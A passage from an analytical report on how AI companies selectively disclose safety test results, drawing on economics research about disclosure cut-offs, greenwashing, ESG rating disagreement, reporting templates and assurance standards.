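The failure most relevant to AI safety arises when outsiders can't tell whether a company has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would affect a company's share price but not its future earnings, which rules out protecting trade secrets as the reason. In his model, investors who hear nothing can't tell whether the manager has any information, so a manager who withholds bad news looks the same to them as one who has nothing to report.

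Dye showed that there is a cut-off score. Companies above it publish and companies below it stay silent. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, derived an equation for the cut-off, which Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, restate in roughly this form:

((1 − q) / q) × (m − c) = H(c)

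Here q is the share of companies that have a result, m is the average score and c is the cut-off. H(c) is the average amount by which scores fall short of the cut-off, counting zero for scores above it. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, a company falls below c with probability c/100, and by c/2 on average, so H(c) is c²/200. The solution is then

c = 100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

If half the companies have a result, the cut-off for publishing it is about 41. Out of 100 companies, 50 have no result, and their true scores average 50. About 21 of the other 50 have results below 41, which average about 21. Together these 71 silent companies average about 41, so readers should assume that score when a company says nothing. A company therefore does better by publishing a score of 45 but withholding a score of 35.

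| Share of companies with a result | Cut-off | Silent companies out of 100 | Silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 | 89 | 9 |
| 50% | 41 | 71 | 21 |
| 90% | 24 | 32 | 22 |
| 99% | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A company that scored 5 gains 36 points by staying silent when half the companies have a result, and still gains 19 when 90% do. This hurts companies that never ran the test, since readers mark them down from 50 to 41 in the first case and to 24 in the second, and they have no easy remedy. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), a later paper on the theory, notes that unraveling fails in several models of this kind because the sender can't prove that it lacks evidence.

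About as many companies hide a test result when 90% have one as when 50% do, so more testing helps less than one might expect. With more testing, more companies have a result they could hide, but the cut-off below which they hide it is lower, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

These readers are also unrealistically well informed. They know how many companies ran the test and how scores are distributed, and they draw the correct inference from both. Readers of a system card usually know neither. An AI company chooses which tests to run on its own models, and outsiders often would not know if it left one out after seeing the result.

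A company sometimes reveals later that it had withheld a result. Kwon and Jung point out that after outsiders discover bad news on their own, a manager may publish a result to show that things are not as bad as people fear. Investors can then infer that the manager had the result all along. This inference is weaker for AI, because a company can often run a new test within days of an embarrassing news story.

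### Selective reporting on pollution

Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, built an economic model of what happens when activists punish selective disclosure. In the model, an activist may audit a company and penalise it for publishing the good parts of its environmental record but not the bad parts. More pressure from activists reduces greenwashing, but it also makes some companies disclose less.

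A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A company has one good fact and one bad fact about its pollution. Its reputation is worth 60 if it publishes only the good fact, 50 if it publishes nothing and 45 if it publishes both. Without audits, it publishes only the good fact. If an audit would reduce its reputation by 40 in that case, and the chance of an audit rises above a quarter, it does better by publishing nothing. If publishing both facts were worth 52, the same threat would lead it to publish both. The outcome therefore depends on whether readers think better of a silent company or one that admits a problem. The actual model is more complete because it derives these values from what readers would infer from each choice.

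Lyon and Maxwell also found that disclosure doesn't rise or fall steadily with a company's expected environmental performance, so a reader can't judge how clean a company is from the length of its report. They suggest that public policy could encourage environmental management systems, which are internal procedures for tracking and controlling pollution. In their model, these systems discourage greenwashing by companies with poor expected performance, perhaps because such a company can no longer pretend not to have the data.

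Some evidence from real companies suggests that scrutiny reduces selective disclosure. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) followed 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They looked for companies that reported relatively harmless impacts while leaving out worse ones. For instance, a company might report eight of its ten kinds of pollution but omit the two that did most of the damage.

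Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that companies that did more environmental damage were less likely to disclose selectively, even though they had more to hide. This was particularly true in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger global norms. The researchers argue that damaging companies attract attention, which makes selective reporting riskier.

The study has a large and varied sample, but it can't show how the same company would have behaved under less scrutiny. The data are also nearly 20 years old. And less selective disclosure doesn't necessarily mean more disclosure, because a company that reports nothing isn't being selective. The finding is therefore compatible with both the honest reporting that activists want and the silence in Lyon and Maxwell's model.

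### What AI companies don't report

AI companies disclose little about their training data, the computing power they use for training, how people use their models, or the effects on society, according to Stanford HAI's summary of the 2025 Transparency Index. Ten of the 13 companies in the index, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published none of the key information on environmental impact, including energy use and carbon emissions.

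Companies publish much more about tests of their models, but often leave out what a reader would need to interpret the results. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that saw the questions in training may score well from memory. The lack of disclosure is not surprising, because a company that published a large overlap would cast doubt on its own scores while its competitors reported theirs without a caveat.

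Wan and colleagues also noticed that the five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. In the unraveling argument, a company always gains by separating itself from those just below it, but customers here don't seem to reward companies enough for doing so.

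The gap is especially clear in benchmark results, because companies readily publish the flattering ones. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compared what developers reported for seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine benchmarks of general capability, but only five of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities, such as bias and resistance to misuse. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the safety benchmarks.

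Stanford HAI notes that developers test for safety internally but rarely report the results on a common set of benchmarks. Some omissions are sensible, since several of the nine benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier and may no longer distinguish between leading models. But companies kept reporting some old capability benchmarks that have the same problem. A missing score could mean that the developer never ran the benchmark, ran it and disliked the result, or considered it obsolete, and readers can't tell which.

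Sometimes a company leaves out an entire document, such as Grok 4's model card or Llama 4's technical report. Google published its Gemini 2.5 model card late, and British lawmakers questioned the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, according to Stanford HAI. By the time a late card appears, people may have already decided to use the model.

Other companies decline to answer questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey for the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. They are also the four lowest-scoring of the nine companies. The unraveling argument, that only the worst companies stay silent, may explain some of this pattern, but the grading method also contributes to it. Completing the survey is one of the indicators, and a company that answers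 can supply evidence that the Future of Life Institute wouldn't otherwise have. Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which didn't (0.88 versus 0.87).

Mistral told Axios that the Institute's approach penalises open models like its own, because the businesses that use them decide which safety controls to add. This is a reasonable objection to some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral couldn't answer questions about matters it controls, such as whistleblower protection.

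A company's refusal to take part in a transparency index is a poor guide to its safety practices. For the 2025 Transparency Index, seven companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The six included Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic had the highest overall score in the AI Safety Index, and the four companies with the lowest scores were also among the six.

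### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had publicly shown that they kept these promises.

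They split the commitments into 30 indicators, each based on the commitments' own wording. For each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, they searched what the company had published up to the end of 2024. The company scored 1 on that indicator if they found enough documentation and 0 if they didn't. They ignored news stories, leaks and outside analyses, so each company largely controlled its own score.

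The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six companies that were then members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. At least one company scored 100% on six of the eight commitments, so demonstrating compliance was usually possible.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the developer's controls. The companies averaged 17% on this commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

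The zeros for 11 companies have at least three possible explanations. Some companies may have left their models unprotected. Others may have had strong security and kept quiet about it. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required a company to publish anything, so a company could keep the others without leaving any public evidence. Wang and colleagues also note that the security commitment made little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

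The White House could have made the answers easier to find. It secured public promises but set up no way to monitor them or inform the public. Wang and colleagues warn that such promises can make a company appear to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. They suggest, for example, that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

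### Publishing the best of several tests

A company can also leave out some runs of a test that it does publish. Imagine that a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests. A company tests it with 200 randomly chosen requests, which should produce about ten harmful answers. By chance, the count might be seven or 13. If the company runs several such tests with new requests and publishes only the lowest rate, the expected results are:

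| Tests run | Average of all tests | Lowest rate, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 2.8% |

With five tests, the company can cut its published rate by a third without improving the model. For a model with a true rate of 6%, it would report about 4.1% on average, making the model look safer than a competitor's with a true rate of 5% that was tested once and reported honestly.

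A team can select favourable results without planning to. It is more likely to suspect a fault in the set-up, and rerun the test, after a bad result than after a good one. If it then publishes the better run, it has selected a favourable result while believing that it corrected an error.

Choosing among different measures has a similar effect. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and a company compares them on ten measures where their scores differ only by chance. The new model will come out ahead on about five. If the company publishes just those five, it can report improvement on every measure shown.

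The problem arises with outside evaluators too. Dranove and Jin describe research on sellers who shop around for ratings and publish only the ones they like. Published ratings are then too high on average, even if every agency is unbiased. An AI company that commissioned three independent tests and released only the best result would mislead readers even if the testers did nothing wrong.

Readers could allow for the selection if they knew how many tests the company ran. The five tests above cover 1,000 requests in total, so their combined result would be more accurate than any one of them. When the company reports only the lowest rate, the extra tests bias the figure instead of making it more reliable.

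### Promises that companies later weaken

Companies can also leave something out by withdrawing what they had published. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic did so in version 3.0 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One of the Institute's reviewers wrote that such changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

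Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. This is understandable, because a careful company that stops alone may hand its lead to a less careful one without making anyone safer. But the companies already had competitors when they made the original pledges, and readers who trusted those pledges had no warning that competition would cancel them.

The same companies now speak more favourably of a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. Their support depends on well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under identical terms that others can verify. No company has promised to go first or defined what would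 start a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A promise with these conditions requires very little of a company for now, because nothing it discovers about its own models can trigger a pause.

Making a pledge and later dropping it resembles publishing a test result only when it is favourable. While the threshold that triggers the pledge is far away, the pledge requires nothing of the company but earns it trust, and points from graders who take frameworks at face value. If the company removes the pledge as the threshold gets closer, it keeps much of that benefit without ever having to do what it promised. Someone who reads only the current framework won't see that the pledge was removed.

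Overall grades can also hide this. Meta's grade rose from D to D+ in the edition that criticised the weakened pledges, and Anthropic's score fell by only 0.01. The Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks over the same period, so new detail elsewhere could offset the loss of a central promise.

A company that openly revises a promise is still more honest than one that keeps it in writing but ignores it. The Institute isn't a neutral observer, since it campaigns on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Readers can compare versions of the framework to check whether a pledge's wording changed, but the reviewers' view of the damage is an opinion.

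### Good reasons to keep quiet

Some information is dangerous to publish. Details of how a company guards its model weights or detects disloyal employees would help thieves, and Wang and colleagues accept this as a possible reason for the low scores on weight security. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, affecting virtually every major operating system and browser. Publishing a complete list before developers had fixed the flaws would have helped criminals.

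The prompts in a safety test can also be dangerous, for instance if they reliably get a model to explain how to make a weapon. Harmless test questions can be worth keeping private too, because they may end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Sometimes the company isn't free to publish, such as when the information came from a government or another company.

Trade secrets are harder to assess. Dye counts information as proprietary if disclosing it could change a company's future earnings, which covers much of what AI companies know about training. Competitors could learn from a detailed account of a model's training data or of how the company divided its computing power. Dranove and Jin cite the economist Boyan Jovanovic, who showed that if the cost of disclosure is the only reason for silence, forcing sellers to disclose does more harm than good. However, that result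 concerns only sellers and their customers. A dangerous AI model could harm many other people, so the benefits of disclosure may be larger than in an ordinary market.

Comparing companies gives some idea of how much secrecy they need. IBM, the top scorer in the Transparency Index, was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. But IBM may have less to lose than a company competing to build the most capable model, so its openness doesn't prove that others could be as open without hurting their business. Anthropic and OpenAI are a better comparison because they compete directly. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough to score on nearly every indicator where OpenAI scored, and on some others. Trade secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding something that a close competitor already publishes.

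Legitimate reasons for silence also protect companies that have no such reason. If readers know that some companies stay quiet about security to avoid helping thieves, they can't treat silence as a sign of bad security, so a company with bad security can stay quiet without giving itself away. This is the problem Dye described, except that the legitimate reason for silence here is secrecy rather than having no results to report.

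Wang and colleagues argue that companies can probably publish more without harming their security, finances or reputation. A company could say that it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether anyone outside the company has examined it, without describing how it works. It could also list the dangerous-capability tests it ran without publishing the prompts, so that readers could at least tell a test that was never run from one whose result was withheld.

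## Would more disclosure or standard disclosure bring agreement?

If AI companies published the results they now leave out, graders would have more facts and might agree more. Disclosure usually has that effect in finance. Stock analysts make more similar forecasts about companies that disclose more, and credit rating agencies disagree less often about companies whose reports are easy to read. The evidence on ESG ratings is mixed, and the best-known study found that raters disagree more about companies that disclose more.

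### More disclosure, more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, studied 5,637 companies in 69 countries from 2004 to 2016. They used ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters, whose ratings business later became Refinitiv. Bloomberg supplied a score out of 100 for how much each company disclosed. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the ratings each company received in a year, which averaged 12.3 points on a 100-point scale.

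Companies that disclose a lot may differ from others in ways that also make them harder to rate. To remove lasting differences between companies, the researchers used firm fixed effects, which compare each company only with itself in other years. When a company's disclosure rose by one standard deviation (15 points), disagreement about it rose by 1.4 points, or about 11% of the average. The increase came from environmental and social disclosures, while governance disclosures made little difference. Christensen and colleagues suggest this is because investors have debated good governance for decades and now largely agree on what it looks like.

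A controversy might also lead a company to disclose more while dividing raters regardless of the disclosure. To address this, the researchers studied laws and stock exchange rules that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times in different countries. Disagreement rose for the affected companies relative to the others, and it had not begun to rise the year before the rules took effect. The researchers advise caution because much of this evidence comes from a few countries and some mandates seem to have achieved little. A revised version of *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, published in 2022, has the same main finding.

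One weakness of the 2019 version is that it measures disagreement using the agencies' raw scores, although Thomson Reuters' scores had a standard deviation of 24.5 points and Sustainalytics' only 9.8. A company that both agencies place one standard deviation below average would get about 26 from Thomson Reuters and 47 from Sustainalytics, a gap of 21 points even though they agree on its relative position. For a company one standard deviation above average, the gap would be about 8 points. This could explain why the study found the most disagreement about the worst-rated companies. It is less likely to explain the disclosure result, because the analysis adjusts for each company's average rating, but rescaled scores would have been more convincing.

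### Why new facts can divide raters

Christensen and colleagues argue that raters tend to fill in missing data in the same way. If a company doesn't report something that most of its competitors do, raters assume it is doing badly. If hardly anyone in the industry reports it, they assume the company is average. Once a company publishes a figure, each rater has to decide whether the figure is good.

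Suppose three raters give a manufacturer the industry average of 50 for safety because it publishes nothing. The manufacturer then reveals that injuries fell from four to three per 100 workers, that its competitors average two, and that one worker died. A rater that rewards improvement might give it 70, one that compares companies might give it 35, and one that penalises deaths heavily might give it 10. The raters agreed at first only because they all made the same guess. They now know more, but they disagree about how to score it.

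Such guesses are common. *The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) reports that a widely used database estimates 80% of its figures for emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy, and about 95% of its figures for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain.

However, raters who lack data agree only if they fill the gaps in similar ways. Kim and colleagues found that ratings diverged especially for private companies and those with complex ownership, which disclose little. Raters rely more on industry benchmarks for these companies, and they define industries differently.

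Disagreement also depends on the type of information. In a later summary of their research, Christensen and colleagues separate inputs, such as having a diversity policy, from outcomes, such as the share of employees who are women. Raters disagreed more about outcomes, and greater disclosure increased disagreement most for these. They worry that raters may therefore prefer to score policies, which are easier to agree on but may change nothing.

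AI graders face the same temptation to score inputs rather than outcomes. Two graders can easily agree on whether a safety framework, which is an input, contains a threshold. It is harder for them to agree on whether a 1% rate of harmful answers, which is an outcome, is acceptable. A grader that scored only written commitments could be very consistent but tell readers little about how models behave.

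### Studies that found the opposite

Kimbrough, Wang, Wei and Zhang describe a contrary result in *Can Corporate ESG Reports Clear Up ESG Ratings Confusion?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). Raters disagreed less about American companies that voluntarily published ESG reports. Disagreement was lower when the reports were longer and higher when they were more positive. The link between reporting and agreement was stronger when an outside firm had checked the report. Raters also agreed more about companies that followed the Global Reporting Initiative's standards at an advanced level.

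This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Christensen and colleagues, especially the result on longer reports. The two teams measured disclosure differently, and one studied only the United States. Companies also choose whether to publish a report and have it checked, so those that do may simply be easier to rate. The comparison around new mandates is better evidence about cause and effect, despite its limits. *ESG Rating Disagreement and ESG Disclosure*, a review of 51 papers by Kimbrough and the same co-authors, concludes that disclosure can reduce disagreement, depending on the kind of disclosure and the institutions around it.

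Agreement may depend partly on whether companies report the same things. Cheng, Lou and Yang (2023), in *ESG Reporting Divergence*, tested this with American companies from 2006 to 2020, using a list of 122 items that a company might report. They measured the similarity of each pair of companies in an industry by dividing the number of items both reported by the number at least one reported. If one company reports emissions, water use, injuries and staff turnover, and another reports emissions, water use and fines, they share two of five items, a similarity of 0.4.

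Raters disagreed more about companies whose reports differed from their peers', even after the researchers adjusted for how much each company disclosed. The effect was small, with disagreement rising by 4.5% of a standard deviation for each one-standard-deviation increase in how much a company's reporting differed. But the same increase made ratings 24% less informative about the company's ESG record in the following year's news. More comparable reporting may therefore improve the accuracy of ratings more than it improves agreement between raters.

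Cheng and colleagues also studied American companies after the EU introduced ESG reporting rules. In industries where many of these companies had European subsidiaries, environmental reports became more alike than in other industries, and raters disagreed less about environmental performance. Other changes could have affected these industries at the same time, but the result fits the idea that uniform reporting reduces disagreement even if more reporting doesn't.

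The results in *ESG Rating Disagreement and Sustainability Reporting* (Arena, Azzone and Piantoni, 2025) are less encouraging. The study looked at large European and American companies and five raters, and found that adopting a reporting standard did not affect how much the raters disagreed, but having an outsider check the report reduced disagreement. Adoption alone may have had no effect because a company can say it follows a standard and still leave out much of what the standard requires.

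### Standardising company data but not ratings

Berg, Jay and colleagues want regulators to standardise what companies disclose, but not how agencies rate it. If all companies counted emissions the same way, agencies could compete on interpreting basic facts rather than collecting them, and the remaining disagreement would be about opinions instead of facts. The researchers also want agencies to publish their methods and use the same categories within environmental, social and governance scores, so that customers can compare agencies or switch between them.

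They first object that a standard rating preserves the faults of today's measures. They imagine a small town that gets all its electricity from a hydroelectric plant. A data centre arrives and buys the plant's whole output at a premium, so the town has to use coal power from the grid. Under the usual accounting, the data centre reports zero emissions, although the coal would not have been burned without it. If every rating agency had to use that figure, the agencies would all agree, but none would have a reason to develop a better measure.

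Fixed ratings are also easier to manipulate, so a company can "hit the target, but miss the point", as Berg, Jay and colleagues put it. For example, if a regulator judged discrimination by the share of managers from disadvantaged groups, a company might reach the desired share while treating those groups as badly as before.

Their other objection is that people want different things. Suppose three investors rank companies A, B and C. The first cares most about climate and ranks them A, B, C. The second cares most about labour and ranks them B, C, A, and the third cares most about corruption and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. An agency can produce one by choosing weights, but the ranking then reflects the agency's priorities. Publishing several clearly labelled ratings would at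 least let each investor find a suitable one.

A single score also permits trade-offs that many people would reject. In another of their examples, a company scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ people, for an average of 40. It could keep that average by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ people better. AI grades that average several domains permit the same kind of trade-off.

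These arguments are persuasive about ratings, but standards for company data can have side effects. Between 2013 and 2016, the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) published lists of the topics that mattered financially in each industry. *A double-edged sword* (Göttsche, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) used a database of environmental and social incidents to compare American companies before and after their industry's list came out. Companies improved on the listed topics and got worse on the others.

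Data on workplace violations and carbon emissions supported the result. Companies changed their internal policies first, and their performance began to shift within 10 to 12 months. The effect on listed topics was stronger at companies that had already faced shareholder proposals on sustainability. SASB had only told companies which topics investors were likely to care about, but this drew effort away from other topics.

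### Reporting templates for AI

AI companies already have several templates. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) is a voluntary, common structure for describing how an organisation governs AI and manages its risks. It grew out of a process the G7 began in 2023. The OECD published a first round of reports from 19 organisations, and CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) counted 25 by May 2026. That month the OECD (2026) launched a streamlined second version of the framework, aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies.

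Organisations answer the Hiroshima questions in prose, according to UDLAP, a Mexican university, so two companies may both describe how they test models without giving figures that a reader could compare. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD also stresses that listing a company is not an endorsement.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a Model Report on each model that may pose the most serious risks. In it, the developer describes the model, documents its tests and safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer sends the report to the EU's AI Office, so outside graders may see only a summary.

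STREAM is a more detailed proposal for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria cover how a test relates to a threat, how testers built and graded it, how they ran the model, how well the model did, how well people did, and what the developer concluded. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a thorough report of a poor test.

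*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 16 were met, fully or in part, by at least one of the three reports. But the best-documented test in Anthropic's report met only 11 of the 23, and the best-documented one in Google DeepMind's met 5 of the 19 that applied. None of the reports gave an example question, fully described how testers had prompted the model, or stated what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong.

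All three authors had helped write STREAM. The reports came out before it did, so this tested how much the standard would add, not whether companies had followed it. Each report had useful details the others lacked, which suggests companies could improve their reports a good deal by copying one another.

One case from the study shows why such details matter. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a test of practical virology in which each question had one correct option. Both scored 59%. The test's developer, SecureBio, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which a model must identify every correct option. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. o3's improvement in a potentially dangerous skill did not show up in the easier format. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so readers couldn't have known how much the choice mattered.

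A fourth approach collects details that are already public instead of asking companies to fill in another form. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on the answer's length. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

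Evaluation Cards also trace each score to the exact part of the benchmark it came from. For instance, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH refers to one portion of a 500-question version. This tracing makes omissions easier to see, but it can't recover details that nobody published.

| Template | What it describes | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | A whole organisation | The questions | The tests and the form of the answers |
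| EU Model Report | One model | The parts of the case for releasing it | Most choices within each test |
| STREAM | Tests of dangerous capabilities | The details that readers need about each test | Which tests to run and how good they are |
| Evaluation Cards | One published result | The labels and fields | Anything that nobody published |

### What a complete safety claim looks like

Suppose a company announces that its new model is "99% safe". A full report of the same result might look like this, with invented figures:

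| Detail | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version that customers have used since 3 March |
| Test set | 1,000 requests for help with fraud, hacking or weapons, all in English |
| Attempts | One per request; with ten attempts, 6% of requests got a harmful answer at least once |
| Judge | An AI model that caught 80 of 100 harmful answers in a check against human readers, and flagged none of 300 harmless ones |
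| Result and error range | The judge flagged 10 of 1,000 answers, or 1%; the 95% range from chance alone is 0.5% to 1.8% |
| Safeguards | A filter screened every request; without it, 4% of requests got a harmful answer on one attempt and 19% within ten |
| Other runs | One earlier run on the same version, with a rate of 1.3% |
| Tests not run | Other languages, long conversations and tasks in which the model uses tools |

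The company could have used the same tests to call its model 99%, 96%, 94% or 81% safe, and it chose the highest figure. A business that plans to run the model without the filter should look at the 4% and 19% rates of harmful answers. Someone worried about persistent attackers should look at the 6% or the 19%. Correcting for harmful answers that the judge misses would raise the 1% rate to about 1.25%.

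Full reporting could easily make graders disagree more. If they saw only "99% safe", they might all award a high score. With the table, one might still award an A because ordinary users have the filter, while another awards a C because of the 19% and a third marks the company down for testing only in English. Christensen and colleagues would predict this. But a reader could see why the grades differ and pick the one that fits the intended use. *The Market for ESG Ratings*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, similarly argues that investors learn more from why ratings disagree than from whether they do.

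### What to standardise now

Companies could adopt a common format for everything in the table without first agreeing on what "safe" means. Raters would still need to judge the facts, but they would no longer have to guess how many attempts a tester made or whether a filter was on. Shared definitions would help too. If one company counts a conversation as one attempt and another counts each message, their figures in an "attempts" column would look comparable when they aren't.

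It is too early to impose a single set of tests, a pass mark or an overall safety score. Automated judges and human experts still disagree about what counts as a harmful or good answer, and the virology test shows that a format can quickly become too easy to separate two models. NIST, the American standards agency, declined to prescribe detailed methods in its 2025 outline for a standard on AI testing because testing methods were changing so fast. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Another NIST draft, from August 2026, helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

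A fixed test also loses its value once developers train for it. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests, both in the test and in ordinary use. Its developer trains it on requests much like those in the test, and the rate falls to 0.5% in the test but only to 4% in ordinary use. A competitor trains its own model on a wide range of requests and gets the rate down to 2% in both. The competitor's model looks four times worse on the test, even though it gives harmful answers half as often in ordinary use.

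Something like this has already happened with tests of general capability. McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies tried out several variants of a model to do well on specific benchmarks, and they warn that the same could happen with safety tests. The SASB study also suggests that companies that focus on the listed harms may let others get worse.

However, if every company runs only its own tests, nobody can compare their models. An independent body could reduce both problems by giving all companies the same test, keeping the questions secret and replacing some of them in each edition. Companies would then have less to train on, and the questions that stayed would allow results to be compared across editions. Readers would have to trust questions they couldn't see, although the body could publish an example and release old questions as it retired them. Companies would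 report the result alongside those of their own tests, so the shared test would not have to cover everything that matters.

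## When can outside verification be trusted?

A shared test with secret questions would help only if readers could trust the body that ran it, and the same is true of anyone outside a company who checks its safety claims. This problem is long-standing in accounting, pollution control and ESG ratings, and research on them gives some idea of when outside checkers report honestly and when they favour the companies they check.

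### Rating, assurance and testing

The phrase "independently reviewed" can describe very different work, even when every reviewer does the job well. Suppose an AI company reports in a system card that its model gives harmful answers to 1% of dangerous requests. A grader reads the card and gives the company a B. An assurance provider examines the company's records and confirms that it ran the test as described and got 1%. A tester sends the model a new set of requests and gets harmful answers to 4% of them.

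| Activity | Main evidence | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Published documents | Weak or missing commitments | False figures and withheld results |
| Assurance | The company's records | Errors, invented figures and some omissions | A test that measures the wrong thing |
| Testing | The model itself | Behaviour that the company's own tests missed | Models and practices that the tester never sees |

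ESG ratings and most AI safety grades are ratings in this sense.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international standards for this kind of checking. Its standard for sustainability reports, ISSA 5000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) describes the two levels of assurance the standard allows.

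Reasonable assurance is the level provided by an ordinary financial audit. The provider gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion that the report follows the reporting rules "in all material respects". This is not a guarantee, because the provider checks samples and has to rely on judgement.

Limited assurance takes less work and ends in a negative statement that nothing came to the provider's attention to suggest that the report is materially wrong. The provider can stop after its checks unless they raise a concern, which it must investigate until it can settle the matter.

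According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), limited assurance can range from just above the point where it adds "clearly more than inconsequential" confidence to just below reasonable assurance. The standard sets no minimum amount of follow-up checking, so two reports labeled "limited assurance" may rest on very different amounts of work.

Outside verification is more likely to catch misreporting when the provider checks a larger sample. Suppose a manufacturer has 100 sites, and five of them under-report injuries. A provider that visits ten sites at random has a 58% chance of missing all five. If it visits 40, the chance falls to 7%.

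Laws that require assurance usually start with limited assurance. The EU will stay at that level for now because a 2026 law dropped the planned move to reasonable assurance, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *Omnibus I Directive Published*.

Under both levels, the company's management decides what to report. An omission can count as a misstatement, but the provider has to notice it. The IAASB gives the example of a mining company that reports on its contribution to the UN's development goals but leaves out the goal on life below water. A provider who doesn't know that mining can contaminate water may never question the omission.

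Providers also have to test plausible explanations. In another of the IAASB's examples, a food company says its emissions fell because a lockdown reduced production. But people probably bought more tinned food during the lockdown, and the sales records show that they did. The provider therefore goes back to management and may also ask for inventory records.

Neither level of assurance shows that the company chose a good measure. In the earlier example, company Y's automated judge flagged 4.89% of answers, although 8% were harmful. An assurance provider could correctly confirm the 4.89% figure. ISSA 5000 allows a provider to accept the work only if there are suitable criteria, such as a recognised reporting framework. AI companies have few such criteria for alignment metrics, so assurance on a system card would currently confirm little more than that the company followed its own description.

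### Raters with something to gain

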